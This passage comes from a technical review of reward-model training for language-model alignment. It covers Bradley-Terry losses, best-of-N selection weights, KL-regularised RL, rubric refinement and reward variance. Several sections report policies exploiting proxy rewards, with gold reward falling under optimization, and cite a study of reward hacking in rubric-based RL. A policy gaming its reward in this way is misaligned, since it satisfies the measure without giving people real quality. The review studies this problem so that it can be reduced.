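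$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\left[\sigma\big(s(y) - s(y')\big)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\left[P(y \succ y')\right].$$

The right-hand side is the average win rate of y against the policy's responses. The left-hand side rises with s(y), so Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by average win rate, even if the underlying preferences are circular.

In the three-response example from search research, Bradley-Terry training wrongly ranked Y above X because the comparisons were uneven, with only one vote in 18 comparing X with Y. If every pair had the same number of votes and the win rates were unchanged, X would come first. The remaining objection is that the average win rate may not be the right target, for instance when a minority cares far more about the outcome than the majority does.

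### How precise the estimates are

Zhu and colleagues work out how quickly the estimates improve for a simplified reward model. Its score is a weighted sum of d fixed features, as if developers froze a language model and trained only the last layer. Let $g_i$ be the true score gap in the i-th of n comparisons and $\hat g_i$ the estimated gap. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat g_i - g_i)^2} \;\le\; \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{G} + e^{-G}},$$

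where C is a constant and G is the largest gap that the model allows. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. The bound also loosens quickly as G grows, by a factor of 18 when G rises from 3 points to 6. When one response almost always wins, the win probability barely changes with the score gap, so the labels contain little information about how large the gap is.

The same analysis covers rankings of K responses. If rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, every pair within them follows the Bradley-Terry model, so a developer can either fit the whole ranking or split it into pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge to the true scores. Fitting the whole ranking is more efficient with large samples, because splitting treats overlapping pairs as if they were independent. In simulations with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings, fitting the whole ranking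 gave smaller errors, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine responses than for rankings of four.

Fitting rankings whole has a modest advantage over splitting them into pairs in at least one case that can be worked out exactly. When all K responses in a ranking are equally good, splitting needs about 6% more rankings than fitting them whole if K is 4, and about 14% more if K is 9. The six pairs from a ranking of four then contain as much information as 3.6 independent comparisons, and the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine contain as much as about 11.

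InstructGPT's developers split rankings into pairs to train the reward model. OpenAI's earlier work on summarization had used comparisons of two outputs, and according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time to speed up the collection of comparisons. The loss averages over all the pairs from a prompt, so a ranking of nine, with 36 pairs, has the same total weight as a ranking of four, with six, and each of its pairs has one-sixth the weight. This is a sensible precaution given how heavily the pairs overlap, though the 36 pairs contain about three times as much information as the six.

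The reward models predicted preferences about as well as one labeler predicts another's. In a test that split the labelers into five groups and trained on four, the models were 72.4% accurate for labelers in the training groups and 69.6% accurate for the group left out.

### Accurate estimates and poor choices

Zhu and colleagues' bound applies to the average error over pairs like those in the training data. Policy training and best-of-N search, however, select for the highest-scoring response, which may be rare in that data.

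Suppose A beats B in 80% of 10,000 comparisons. A third response, C, is no better than B and appears in only one comparison, against B, which it has a 50% chance of winning. If C wins, maximum likelihood gives it the highest score the model allows, say 5 points above B, while A scores only about 1.4 points above B. The mean squared error in the score gaps across all comparisons is only about 0.003, but selecting the top-scoring response would give C. More comparisons of A with B would reduce the average error further without changing that choice.

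Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist at any sample size. They construct a problem with four possible responses in which the average loss of true reward from always choosing the top-scoring one never falls below 0.1. Their remedy, pessimism, is to score each policy by the lowest value it gets under any reward function that is plausible given the data, then choose the policy with the highest score. In the example above, C's plausible scores extend far below A's, so the pessimistic choice is A. In their four-response problem, the loss under pessimism shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

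This guarantee generally requires comparisons that accurately determine the scores of the best responses, but not good coverage of the bad ones. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on pessimistic maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. This supports pairwise training, because no other loss on the same comparisons can achieve a better worst-case rate. It also means that the main weakness of the case is the data. If developers compare random pairs of responses, only one pair in 400 consists of two responses from the best 5%.

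Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning acts as a rough form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy close to responses that the training data cover. Best-of-N has no such penalty, and its only comparable safeguard is a small N.

### What changes with neural networks

Most responses in preference data appear in a single comparison, so no chain of comparisons links them. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times. Each model appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average, which is ample for estimating 130 separate scores. A preference dataset with N responses typically has N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores requires on the order of N log N, so a reward model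 can work only by generalizing from features that the responses share.

Sun and colleagues prove that it can do so in principle. They analyze a small neural network that takes fixed embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text) and learns to output a score. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error in the predicted preference probabilities shrinks at least as fast as

$$n^{-k/(k+d)},$$

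where d is the length of the embedding and k grows with the smoothness of the true reward. This rate is very slow when d is large. With k = 2, halving the bound takes 32 times as many comparisons if the embedding has 8 numbers, but $2^{1001}$ times as many if it has 2,000, and embeddings often have thousands. The theorem therefore establishes that Bradley-Terry training converges, but it can't explain why tens of thousands of comparisons are enough in practice. The likely explanation is that reward depends on far fewer directions than the embedding has.

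Developers usually train the whole network, which is harder to analyze. Zhu and colleagues show that the true scores still minimize the expected loss when the reward is a nonlinear function of the parameters. But their error bound then includes a term that doesn't shrink with more data, and they leave open whether a better analysis could remove it. If the network can't represent the true reward, the weights on pairs matter again.

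### Learning only the order

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to give accurate preference probabilities if it orders every pair of responses correctly, a property they call order consistency. Such a model is an increasing function of the true reward, so selecting the best of several responses gives the same result under either. The argument holds for best-of-N but not for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which also uses the gaps between scores.

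They also prove that, under assumptions about how reliable the labels are, a model that closely matches noisy labels must match the true order on most pairs. However, the result requires the model to agree with more than 85% of the labels. If InstructGPT's labels are typical, not even a perfect predictor of the majority view would reach that level.

If only order matters, simpler training methods become available. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two examples, label the winner 1 and the loser 0, and train a classifier to predict the label from the prompt and one response. The classifier's log odds of winning serve as the reward. This pointwise objective works with any standard classifier, including boosted decision trees.

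With unlimited data and a flexible model, the classifier predicts each response's average win rate. When both responses in each pair are random draws from the policy, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by the same quantity, so the two methods would put the responses to a prompt in the same order. Any difference in practice must come from limited data or from how the models learn.

Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs. They used three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, each with and without fine-tuning on demonstrations, and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Existing reward models served as the gold reward. A simulated annotator used their scores to label each comparison, preferring the better of two responses with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the gap in gold reward and β sets the annotator's reliability. Sun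 and colleagues varied β to produce error rates from 5% to 38%, and varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000. They then measured how much the gold reward improved under best-of-500.

Classification generally did better than Bradley-Terry training, except when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, and its results fell less as errors increased. The simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, up to the scale of the scores, so a wrong preference model can't explain why Bradley-Terry training did worse. The disagreement among InstructGPT's labelers implies an error rate of 16% to 27% relative to the majority view, which is in the range where classification did better. But Sun and colleagues trained small models on embeddings, and the ranking of methods may differ when developers train a whole language model.

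The choice of pairs also mattered. When each training pair consisted of the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, standard training often failed to produce a reward model that improved the gold reward at all. Adding variety by comparing responses to different prompts helped greatly in this case, but little when the pairs were the best and worst of ten. Randomly chosen pairs had average reward gaps about as small as those of the middle-ranked pairs. A gold reward model can easily compare answers to unrelated questions, but human annotators would probably find this difficult.

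These results seem to conflict with Sun and colleagues' advice, drawn from their own theory, to compare responses that are close in quality. Such comparisons give the most precise estimate of the quality gap between the two responses. But a reward model generalizes by learning how strongly each feature affects quality, and comparing two nearly identical responses provides almost no information about that. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the most informative pairs for this purpose are those in which the better response wins about 92% of the time.

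### Comparisons or ratings

Developers can also collect ratings of single responses and train a reward model on them by regression. For years nobody could compare this approach fairly with pairwise training, because public datasets had only one kind of label or derived one from the other. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds for the same prompts and responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated each response on a five-point scale, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

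The Nvidia team trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, using 6,766 pairs. They compared the plain Bradley-Terry loss with two versions that use the strength of the preference, m, which ranges from 1 to 3. The margin version, which Meta had used for Llama 2, replaces the score gap t with t − m. The scaled version multiplies the loss by m, which is like repeating the clearer comparisons in the dataset. The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 response pairs in four categories. The Chat-Hard category tests whether models can tell great responses from merely good ones.

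| Training | Overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little so long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. The best versions of each differ by only 0.3 points. Plain Bradley-Terry training scores somewhat lower. It trails regression by almost 4 points on Chat-Hard, although it has the highest accuracy of the five approaches on reasoning problems. The Chat-Hard gap is mild evidence that the plain loss makes poor use of data on differences between good responses. The two kinds of label seem to contain different information. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of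 pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, which helps explain why training on both kinds of label worked best.

The labels were unusually clean because Wang and colleagues discarded outlying judgments, then dropped pairs on which annotators still disagreed widely or whose average preference was near zero. This raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.88. Sun and colleagues' simulations suggest that clean labels favor Bradley-Terry training, so noisier data might have widened regression's lead. In addition, RewardBench measures pairwise accuracy, not the quality of the resulting policies.

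Later work supports combining the two. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network with two outputs, a Bradley-Terry score and a set of predicted ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. With a 2-billion-parameter model and 40,000 comparisons, adding the ratings raised the RewardBench accuracy of the Bradley-Terry score from 64.2 to 71.0. With 400,000 comparisons the gain was smaller, from 68.2 to 72.8. The combined model had more labels, so this isn't a matched comparison of losses like Wang and colleagues'.

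Other researchers have questioned whether a reward model should score each response separately. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robot videos, processes two videos together and predicts which one better follows the instruction. Replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with this method raised Kendall's tau from 0.325 to 0.655. Wang and colleagues found the opposite for text, where models that read both responses before choosing reached at most 90.0 on RewardBench. Both studies still used pairwise training labels.

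Plain Bradley-Terry training remains common. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for learning rewards from pairwise preferences, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses it to train a 72-billion-parameter reward model. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) extends the same likelihood to reward models that reason in text before judging.

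The clearest warning against relying on pairwise training comes from tests that optimize against the reward model. When Zhang and colleagues used a plain Bradley-Terry model with 2 billion parameters for best-of-N, with N up to 405 and prompts like those in its training data, the gold reward fell as N increased. Under PPO, the gold reward rose slowly and then declined, while the proxy reward kept climbing. With a model that also learned from ratings, the gold reward rose steadily in both tests. In another test, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and unfamiliar prompts, the plain model showed no clear overoptimization, but it still produced lower gold rewards than the combined model.

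## The case for concentrating on the best responses

A reward model can order nearly every pair of responses correctly and still select poor ones, because optimization relies on a small part of its ranking. For best-of-N, a short calculation gives the exact weight of each part of the ranking.

### Where the winning response comes from

Take one prompt and give each response a quantile u, the share of the policy's responses to that prompt with a lower proxy score. If no scores tie, a random response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Now sample N responses. One at quantile u wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability $u^{N-1}$. Any of the N may be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density $N u^{N-1}$. If Q(u) is the mean true reward of responses at quantile u, the expected true reward after selection is

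$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a full proof, building on *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025). The scores enter the formula only through u, so any change that keeps their order leaves $V_N$ unchanged. The table shows how quickly the weight shifts to the top-ranked responses as N grows. Its last row gives the corresponding shares for NDCG's logarithmic discount.

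| Weighting | Top-scoring 10% | Top-scoring 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One random response | 10% | 1% |
| Best-of-4 | 34.4% | 3.9% |
| Best-of-16 | 81.5% | 14.9% |
| Best-of-64 | 99.9% | 47.4% |
| Best-of-256 | 100% | 92.4% |
| NDCG discount, list of 1,000 | 17.0% | 3.7% |

At N = 64, nearly half the weight lies above the 99th percentile, where a serious defect may hardly affect pairwise accuracy. For example, a reward model might order responses perfectly, except that a stock phrase, found in 1% of responses regardless of quality, lifts their scores above all the others. Its pairwise accuracy would still be 99%. If true reward is also measured as a quantile, a perfect reward model would average 0.985 under best-of-64. The defective model would average only 0.755, because about 47% of batches of 64 contain the phrase and the responses chosen from those batches have an average quality of 0.5. The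 same model would average 0.788 at N = 4 and 0.876 at N = 16, so a defect in 1% of responses is enough to cause overoptimization. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N can get worse with more samples only if Q turns downward somewhere, though in their tests on real response pools such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation.

The identity also has an exact version for a finite pool. If a pool holds K responses, the one ranked j-th from the bottom is the best in a share

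$$\binom{j-1}{N-1} \Big/ \binom{K}{N}$$

of all possible draws of N. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* recommends averaging true rewards with rank-based weights of this kind, because it uses the samples more efficiently than running best-of-N many times and allows their reuse for different N. For five responses and N = 3, the weights from the top down are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. This is why only the swap at the top mattered in the earlier five-response example with three responses drawn.

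Ties complicate this a little. In the experiments of *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), only 6% to 40% of the reward values in a prompt's pool were distinct, depending on the configuration, because the rewards were stored at low numerical precision. When the highest scores tie, best-of-N picks among them at random. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) points out that as N grows, selection approaches a uniform choice among the responses tied at the maximum, so further sampling can't separate them.

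### How this differs from NDCG

Like DCG, the quality of best-of-N is a sum of true rewards weighted by position, so it is a kind of discounted cumulative gain. The discount in NDCG reflects how far down a list people read, while the best-of-N weight is the probability that the chosen response came from a given position.

On a list of 1,000 responses, NDCG's discount gives the first ten positions about the same share of the weight as best-of-4 does, and far less than best-of-64. (This leaves out the gains, which favor high grades wherever they appear.) With NDCG, tenth place has 29% of the weight of first place, and hundredth place has 15%. With best-of-64, drawing from the same 1,000 responses, tenth place has 56% of the weight of first, but hundredth place has only 0.1%. Compared with best-of-64, NDCG therefore exaggerates the importance of which response comes exactly first and of the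 order well below the top.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, prove a surprising consequence of the slow logarithmic decay. As the list gets longer, the NDCG of every ranking function tends to 1, however bad the ranking. NDCG can still tell two substantially different rankers apart, and does so consistently on large enough lists, but a value near 1 on a pool of many hundreds of responses is no evidence of a good reward model. They also analyze steeper discounts of the form $r^{-b}$, where r is the position and b lies between 0 and 1. For items that are simply relevant or irrelevant, NDCG then tends to a limit proportional to

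$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1-u)^{-b}\,du,$$

which has the same form as the best-of-N identity. Setting b to about 0.84 gives the top 1% the same weight as best-of-64. Even then, the top 10% has only 69% of the total, so no discount of this form reproduces best-of-N closely.

### The same argument for reinforcement learning

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to training with a KL penalty. It assumes that for each prompt, the gold rewards of the starting policy's responses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the proxy reward is a function f of the gold reward and has the same uniform distribution, so the proxy can reorder the responses but not change the overall distribution of scores. The last assumption is that training reaches the exact optimum, which weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$.

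Under these assumptions the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting policy's responses is $Z = \beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$, whatever f is. Dividing by Z gives the theorem:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{Z} \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, f^{-1}(u)\, du.$$

The win rate is the probability that a response from the trained policy is truly better than one from the starting policy. Here $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true reward of the response at proxy quantile u, so it corresponds to Q(u), with an exponential weight in place of $N u^{N-1}$. The KL divergence depends only on β, so for a given β a bad proxy moves the policy as far from its starting point as a perfect one but produces a lower win rate.

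The two weightings are nearly the same in practice. With β = 0.1 the KL divergence is 1.30, about that of best-of-9, and with β = 0.01 it is 3.61, about that of best-of-99. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) note in *InfAlign* that the two match exactly if developers use the logarithm of the quantile as the reward. The exponential weight then becomes $u^{1/\beta}$, which is best-of-N with N = 1 + 1/β. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) compares best-of-N with the optimum of KL-constrained reinforcement learning on random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes. For every N up to 1,000, the KL divergence between the two stayed below 0.01.

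The win rates in the next table are calculated from the formula in *Chasing the Tail*, for a perfect proxy and four faulty ones. The paper doesn't report these win rates itself.

| Proxy's ordering | Pairwise accuracy | Win rate, β = 0.1 | Win rate, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| Best tenth reversed | 99% | 0.890 | 0.910 |
| Worst tenth reversed | 99% | 0.900 | 0.990 |
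| Worst nine-tenths reversed | 19% | 0.642 | 0.990 |
| Best 1% and worst 1% exchanged | 96% | 0.806 | 0.364 |

Reversing the order of the best tenth of responses misorders as many pairs as reversing the worst tenth. Reversing the best tenth lowers policy quality by 0.010 at β = 0.1 and 0.080 at β = 0.01, while reversing the worst tenth lowers it by about a millionth at β = 0.1 and even less at β = 0.01. Under strong optimization (small β), a proxy that gets 81% of pairs wrong does as well as a perfect one, because the best tenth are still on top and in order. The same proxy does badly under weaker optimization (large β), where the middle of the ranking can't be ignored.

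Reversing the best tenth does only limited damage. No response moves by more than a tenth of the ranking, so the win rate can't fall by more than 0.1 at any β. As β shrinks, the win rate rises to about 0.925 and then falls back toward 0.900, which is mild overoptimization. Zhang and colleagues write that the win rate "collapses" when the proxy is inaccurate in the high-reward region. Such a collapse requires the proxy to misorder a much larger share of responses, or to give top scores to bad ones, as in the last row of the table.

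The exponential weight applies to responses with high *proxy* scores, which may include poor ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ranking the best responses accurately is enough to guide reinforcement learning effectively, but this holds only if the reward model also scores all other responses below them. A reward model trained solely to tell excellent responses from great ones has not been trained to do this.

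Assuming a uniform gold reward is harmless if the goal is a high win rate. Balashankar and colleagues prove that replacing each response's reward with the share of the policy's responses it beats always gives a uniform distribution, provided there are no ties. Assuming a uniform proxy is stronger, since reinforcement learning normally uses raw scores. When Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a Bradley-Terry reward model, the scores were far from uniform for most prompts, and the deviation varied by prompt. If a reward model's highest scores are close together, training only weakly favors the best of those responses. The requirement that equally good responses get equal proxy scores is also unrealistic, but replacing $f^{-1}(u)$ with the average Q(u) removes it without changing the argument. The assumption that training reaches an exact optimum is harder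 to remove, since *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that reward errors on responses the starting policy rarely produces have a negligible effect on policy-gradient training.

Balashankar and colleagues changed the reward to emphasize the best responses during policy training. They converted the scores of an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model to quantiles u, using 100 sampled responses per prompt, and trained the policy by PPO with $e^{10u}$ as the reward. When they ran best-of-4 on the trained policies, win rates against the starting policy were up to 3% higher than with the best competing method on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarization. For harmlessness, they used the reward $-e^{-10u}$, which emphasizes the worst responses, because an attacker who tries a prompt N times needs only one bad response. This gained up to 5%. It therefore makes sense to concentrate on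 the best responses when the person selecting among them wants a good one.

### Rubrics refined on good and great responses

Excellent responses for training a reward model are hard to find because the starting policy seldom produces any. Responses from a stronger model are easy to get, but a reward model may learn that model's stylistic habits instead of quality. Zhang and colleagues propose using rubrics to avoid this, since explicit criteria needn't mention style.

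In this method, a language model first writes a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for a prompt. The same model then revises the rubric to distinguish between two given responses. The iterative version repeats this revision, each time using the current rubric to score a pool of candidate responses and taking the top two as the next pair.

On one medical prompt, revising the rubric separated two responses that had both scored 18 out of 20. Both correctly diagnosed a blood clot behind the eyes, but only the first called for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which was a criterion in the revised rubric. The first response then scored 25 out of 27 and the second scored 22.

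In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini checked responses against them. Zhang and colleagues trained the policy, the open model Qwen3-8B-Base, with GRPO, an algorithm that compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the most diverse rubrics, the pool contained 16 responses per prompt from a range of leading models. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policies' responses with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model.

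The first four columns of numbers below give the percentage of comparisons the trained policy won. Of the two general columns, one covers a hand-picked set of prompts and the other covers prompts from LMArena, a site where the public compares chatbots. The last two columns give the percentage of high-reward response pairs sampled from Qwen3-8B, and of low-reward pairs sampled from the base model, on which the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's preference.

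| Rubric | General, hand-picked | General, LMArena | Health | Finance | Accuracy, high-reward | Accuracy, low-reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3 | 29.7 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| One good pair | 33.5 | 32.8 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| One great pair | 36.8 | 33.1 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7 | 34.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

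The cleanest comparison is between one good pair and one great pair, because the amount of revision is the same. Great pairs gave win rates 3 to 4 points higher on three of the four prompt sets, but only 0.3 points higher on LMArena. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the LMArena difference could be noise. The larger gains from four great pairs are harder to interpret because there was no version with four good pairs, and some of the improvement may come from revising the rubric more often.

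Accuracy followed the pattern the theory predicts. Compared with the initial rubric, one great pair raised accuracy by 5.5 points on high-reward pairs and 0.5 on low-reward ones, whereas one good pair raised both by about 2 points. Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, so accuracy below 50% doesn't mean that a rubric did worse than chance. Counting ties this way also makes the improvement ambiguous, because a rubric could go from 40.3% to 49.2% by randomly breaking ties on 18% of the pairs and getting half of them right. The rise in win rates suggests that the new criteria did better than random tie-breaking. Still, high-reward accuracy doesn't explain all the differences between policies. The diverse rubrics produced the best policies in every column but scored slightly lower on high-reward pairs than the rubrics from four great pairs, although that gap is also within sampling error.

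In longer training runs on health and finance, performance with the initial rubrics, or with rubrics revised on a single pair, peaked early and then dropped quickly. With iteratively refined, diverse rubrics, it held up for much longer and declined only late in training, so better rubrics delayed overoptimization but didn't prevent it.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results, so that disagreements between two models wouldn't obscure the effect of the response pairs. A policy could therefore win by producing responses that GPT-4.1 tends to rate highly. Scores on HealthBench and PRBench are a useful check because their rubrics come from experts. These scores rose from 0.300 to 0.351 in health and from 0.269 to 0.302 in finance between the initial and the most refined rubrics. However, one good pair lowered the health score to 0.291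 while raising the win rate.

*RuACT* (2026) also tries to recover differences that a rubric misses, by splitting criteria that nearly all responses satisfy into finer ones. On medical prompts, this increased the spread of rewards among responses to the same prompt by 10% to 11%. The full method raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's medical score to 56.3, compared with 53.6 for ordinary GRPO. But GRPO with dynamic sampling, which changes how training data is sampled but not the rubric, also reached 56.3, so a finer rubric may not be the only way to get this gain.

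Rubrics have their own weakness in judging the best responses. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things a response should contain, and only 8.6% to errors and other things it should avoid. After training, responses satisfied 42.5% of the "contain" criteria, up from 27.6%, but only 49.6% of the "avoid" criteria, down from 51.6%. Refining rubrics on great responses might make this imbalance worse. Zhang and colleagues sorted the revisions by type and found that good pairs produced 56.5% of those that added penalties or prohibitions and 67.2% of those that corrected errors. Great pairs more often led to splitting complex criteria into parts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that on unfamiliar prompts, true quality rises and then declines under rubric rewards, as Gao and colleagues found with learned reward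 models.

### Bradley-Terry models trained on great responses

The main results concern rubrics, so they don't show that a Bradley-Terry model would benefit from the same focus. Zhang and colleagues tested this in one smaller experiment that used only health prompts. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on GPT-4.1's preferences between pairs of responses, then used each one to train the policy.

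| Reward used in training | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, policy's own responses | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Bradley-Terry, great responses | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Bradley-Terry, both | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric, one great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric, four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Training only on great responses made the Bradley-Terry model worse. All of those responses came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the training data included none of the kind of text the model would have to score at the start of reinforcement learning. Adding them to the policy's own responses raised the win rate by about 4 points but left the HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model picked up superficial features that the judge favors. They had only about 5,000 great pairs, and they note that others have successfully trained Bradley-Terry models on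 responses from other models, with up to 20 million examples.

Comparisons between great responses seem to help when the training data also includes a policy's own responses, at least as judged by GPT-4.1. But the test changed the data and kept the pairwise loss, so it did not cover a loss that gives more weight to the top of a ranking.

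## The case that the optimizer decides which errors matter

The comparison with search stops holding once training starts, because the policy shifts toward responses the reward model scores highly. The reward model's mistakes therefore help determine which responses it has to score next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, calls generalization to unseen prompts, responses and policies the central obstacle in reward modeling. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores, which search metrics don't measure. Some researchers conclude that nobody can tell how much an error matters without knowing the policy and the training algorithm.

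### How scores become updates

PPO, GRPO and their relatives are policy gradient methods, which means they adjust the policy in the direction that raises its average reward fastest. The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable number per response, called a logit, where each response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. If V is the policy's current average reward, and there is no KL penalty, the logit of response y changes at the rate

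$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big).$$

The term in parentheses is called the advantage. A response's logit rises only if the response scores above the current average, and the rate is proportional to the response's own probability. A response that the policy hardly ever writes therefore gains very slowly at first, however high its score. Summing the squares of these rates gives the speed at which the average reward improves:

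$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \sum_y \pi(y)^2 \big(r(y)-V\big)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\big(r(y)-V\big)^2 .$$

The right-hand side is the reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's responses to a prompt. If all the likely responses score about the same, training is slow even when the reward model ranks them perfectly.

### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a similar result for language models that write one token at a time. Let t be the training time until the average reward on some prompt has risen by a chosen amount. The reward can be the proxy or the gold reward. Then

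$$t \;\ge\; \frac{C}{\big(\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0}\, r(x,y)\right]\big)^{1/3}},$$

where the variance is that of the proxy scores under the starting policy $\pi_0$, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the chosen improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the network's sensitivity to its parameters. If the variance falls by a factor of a thousand, the minimum time rises tenfold. The difficult step in the proof is to rule out a gradient that starts small and then grows quickly. High variance doesn't guarantee fast training, since the theorem gives only a lower limit on the time.

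A reward model can have perfect pairwise accuracy and arbitrarily low reward variance. For a policy with one logit per response, Razin and colleagues construct a reward model that ranks every response correctly but keeps all its scores within a range of width 1/T, where T can be arbitrarily large. Improving the gold reward then takes time at least proportional to T. A second reward model gives one good response a score of 1 and orders nearly all the other pairs incorrectly, yet it improves the policy in time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the good response's initial probability.

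They also prove that the best reward model can depend on the policy. Suppose there are two good responses, A and B. One reward model gives a high score to A and the other to B, while one policy often writes A but almost never B, and the other policy does the reverse. Each reward model then quickly improves the policy that often writes its high-scoring response, but improves the other policy arbitrarily slowly.

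Multiplying all the scores by a large number, an obvious remedy, made no notable difference in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues. They point out that it also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples. They trained with Adam, which rescales updates by the recent size of the gradients, so a uniform change of scale should have little effect except to weaken the KL penalty.

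### Tests on language models

Razin and colleagues' main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, as the policy and ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the gold reward. They trained five Bradley-Terry reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate model with low variance by shrinking the gold reward's scores a thousandfold on half of the prompts.

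| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Each model's scores were divided by their standard deviation across all prompts and responses before these variances were computed. The gold reward's variance of 0.256 therefore means that only about a quarter of its total variance is between responses to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, and a policy can't use it to increase its reward because it can't choose its prompts.

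The shrunken gold reward improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy could raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward did. With longer training, the gold reward leveled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

After one epoch, the rise in gold reward across the six proxies had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of the two. But the negative correlation for accuracy depends on the artificial model, because among the five trained models variance and accuracy on the policy's responses fall together. In three similar experiments with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation between variance and the rise in gold reward was only 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39. Variance was better at predicting the rise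 in *proxy* reward, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.98 in all four experiments. It seems to predict how fast a policy learns what the reward model rewards, whether or not that also raises gold reward.

A second set of experiments used four public reward models. The table shows the rise in gold reward for each combination, with each reward model's RewardBench score in parentheses. "SFT" means fine-tuned on demonstrations, and "Instruct" means the developer's finished version.

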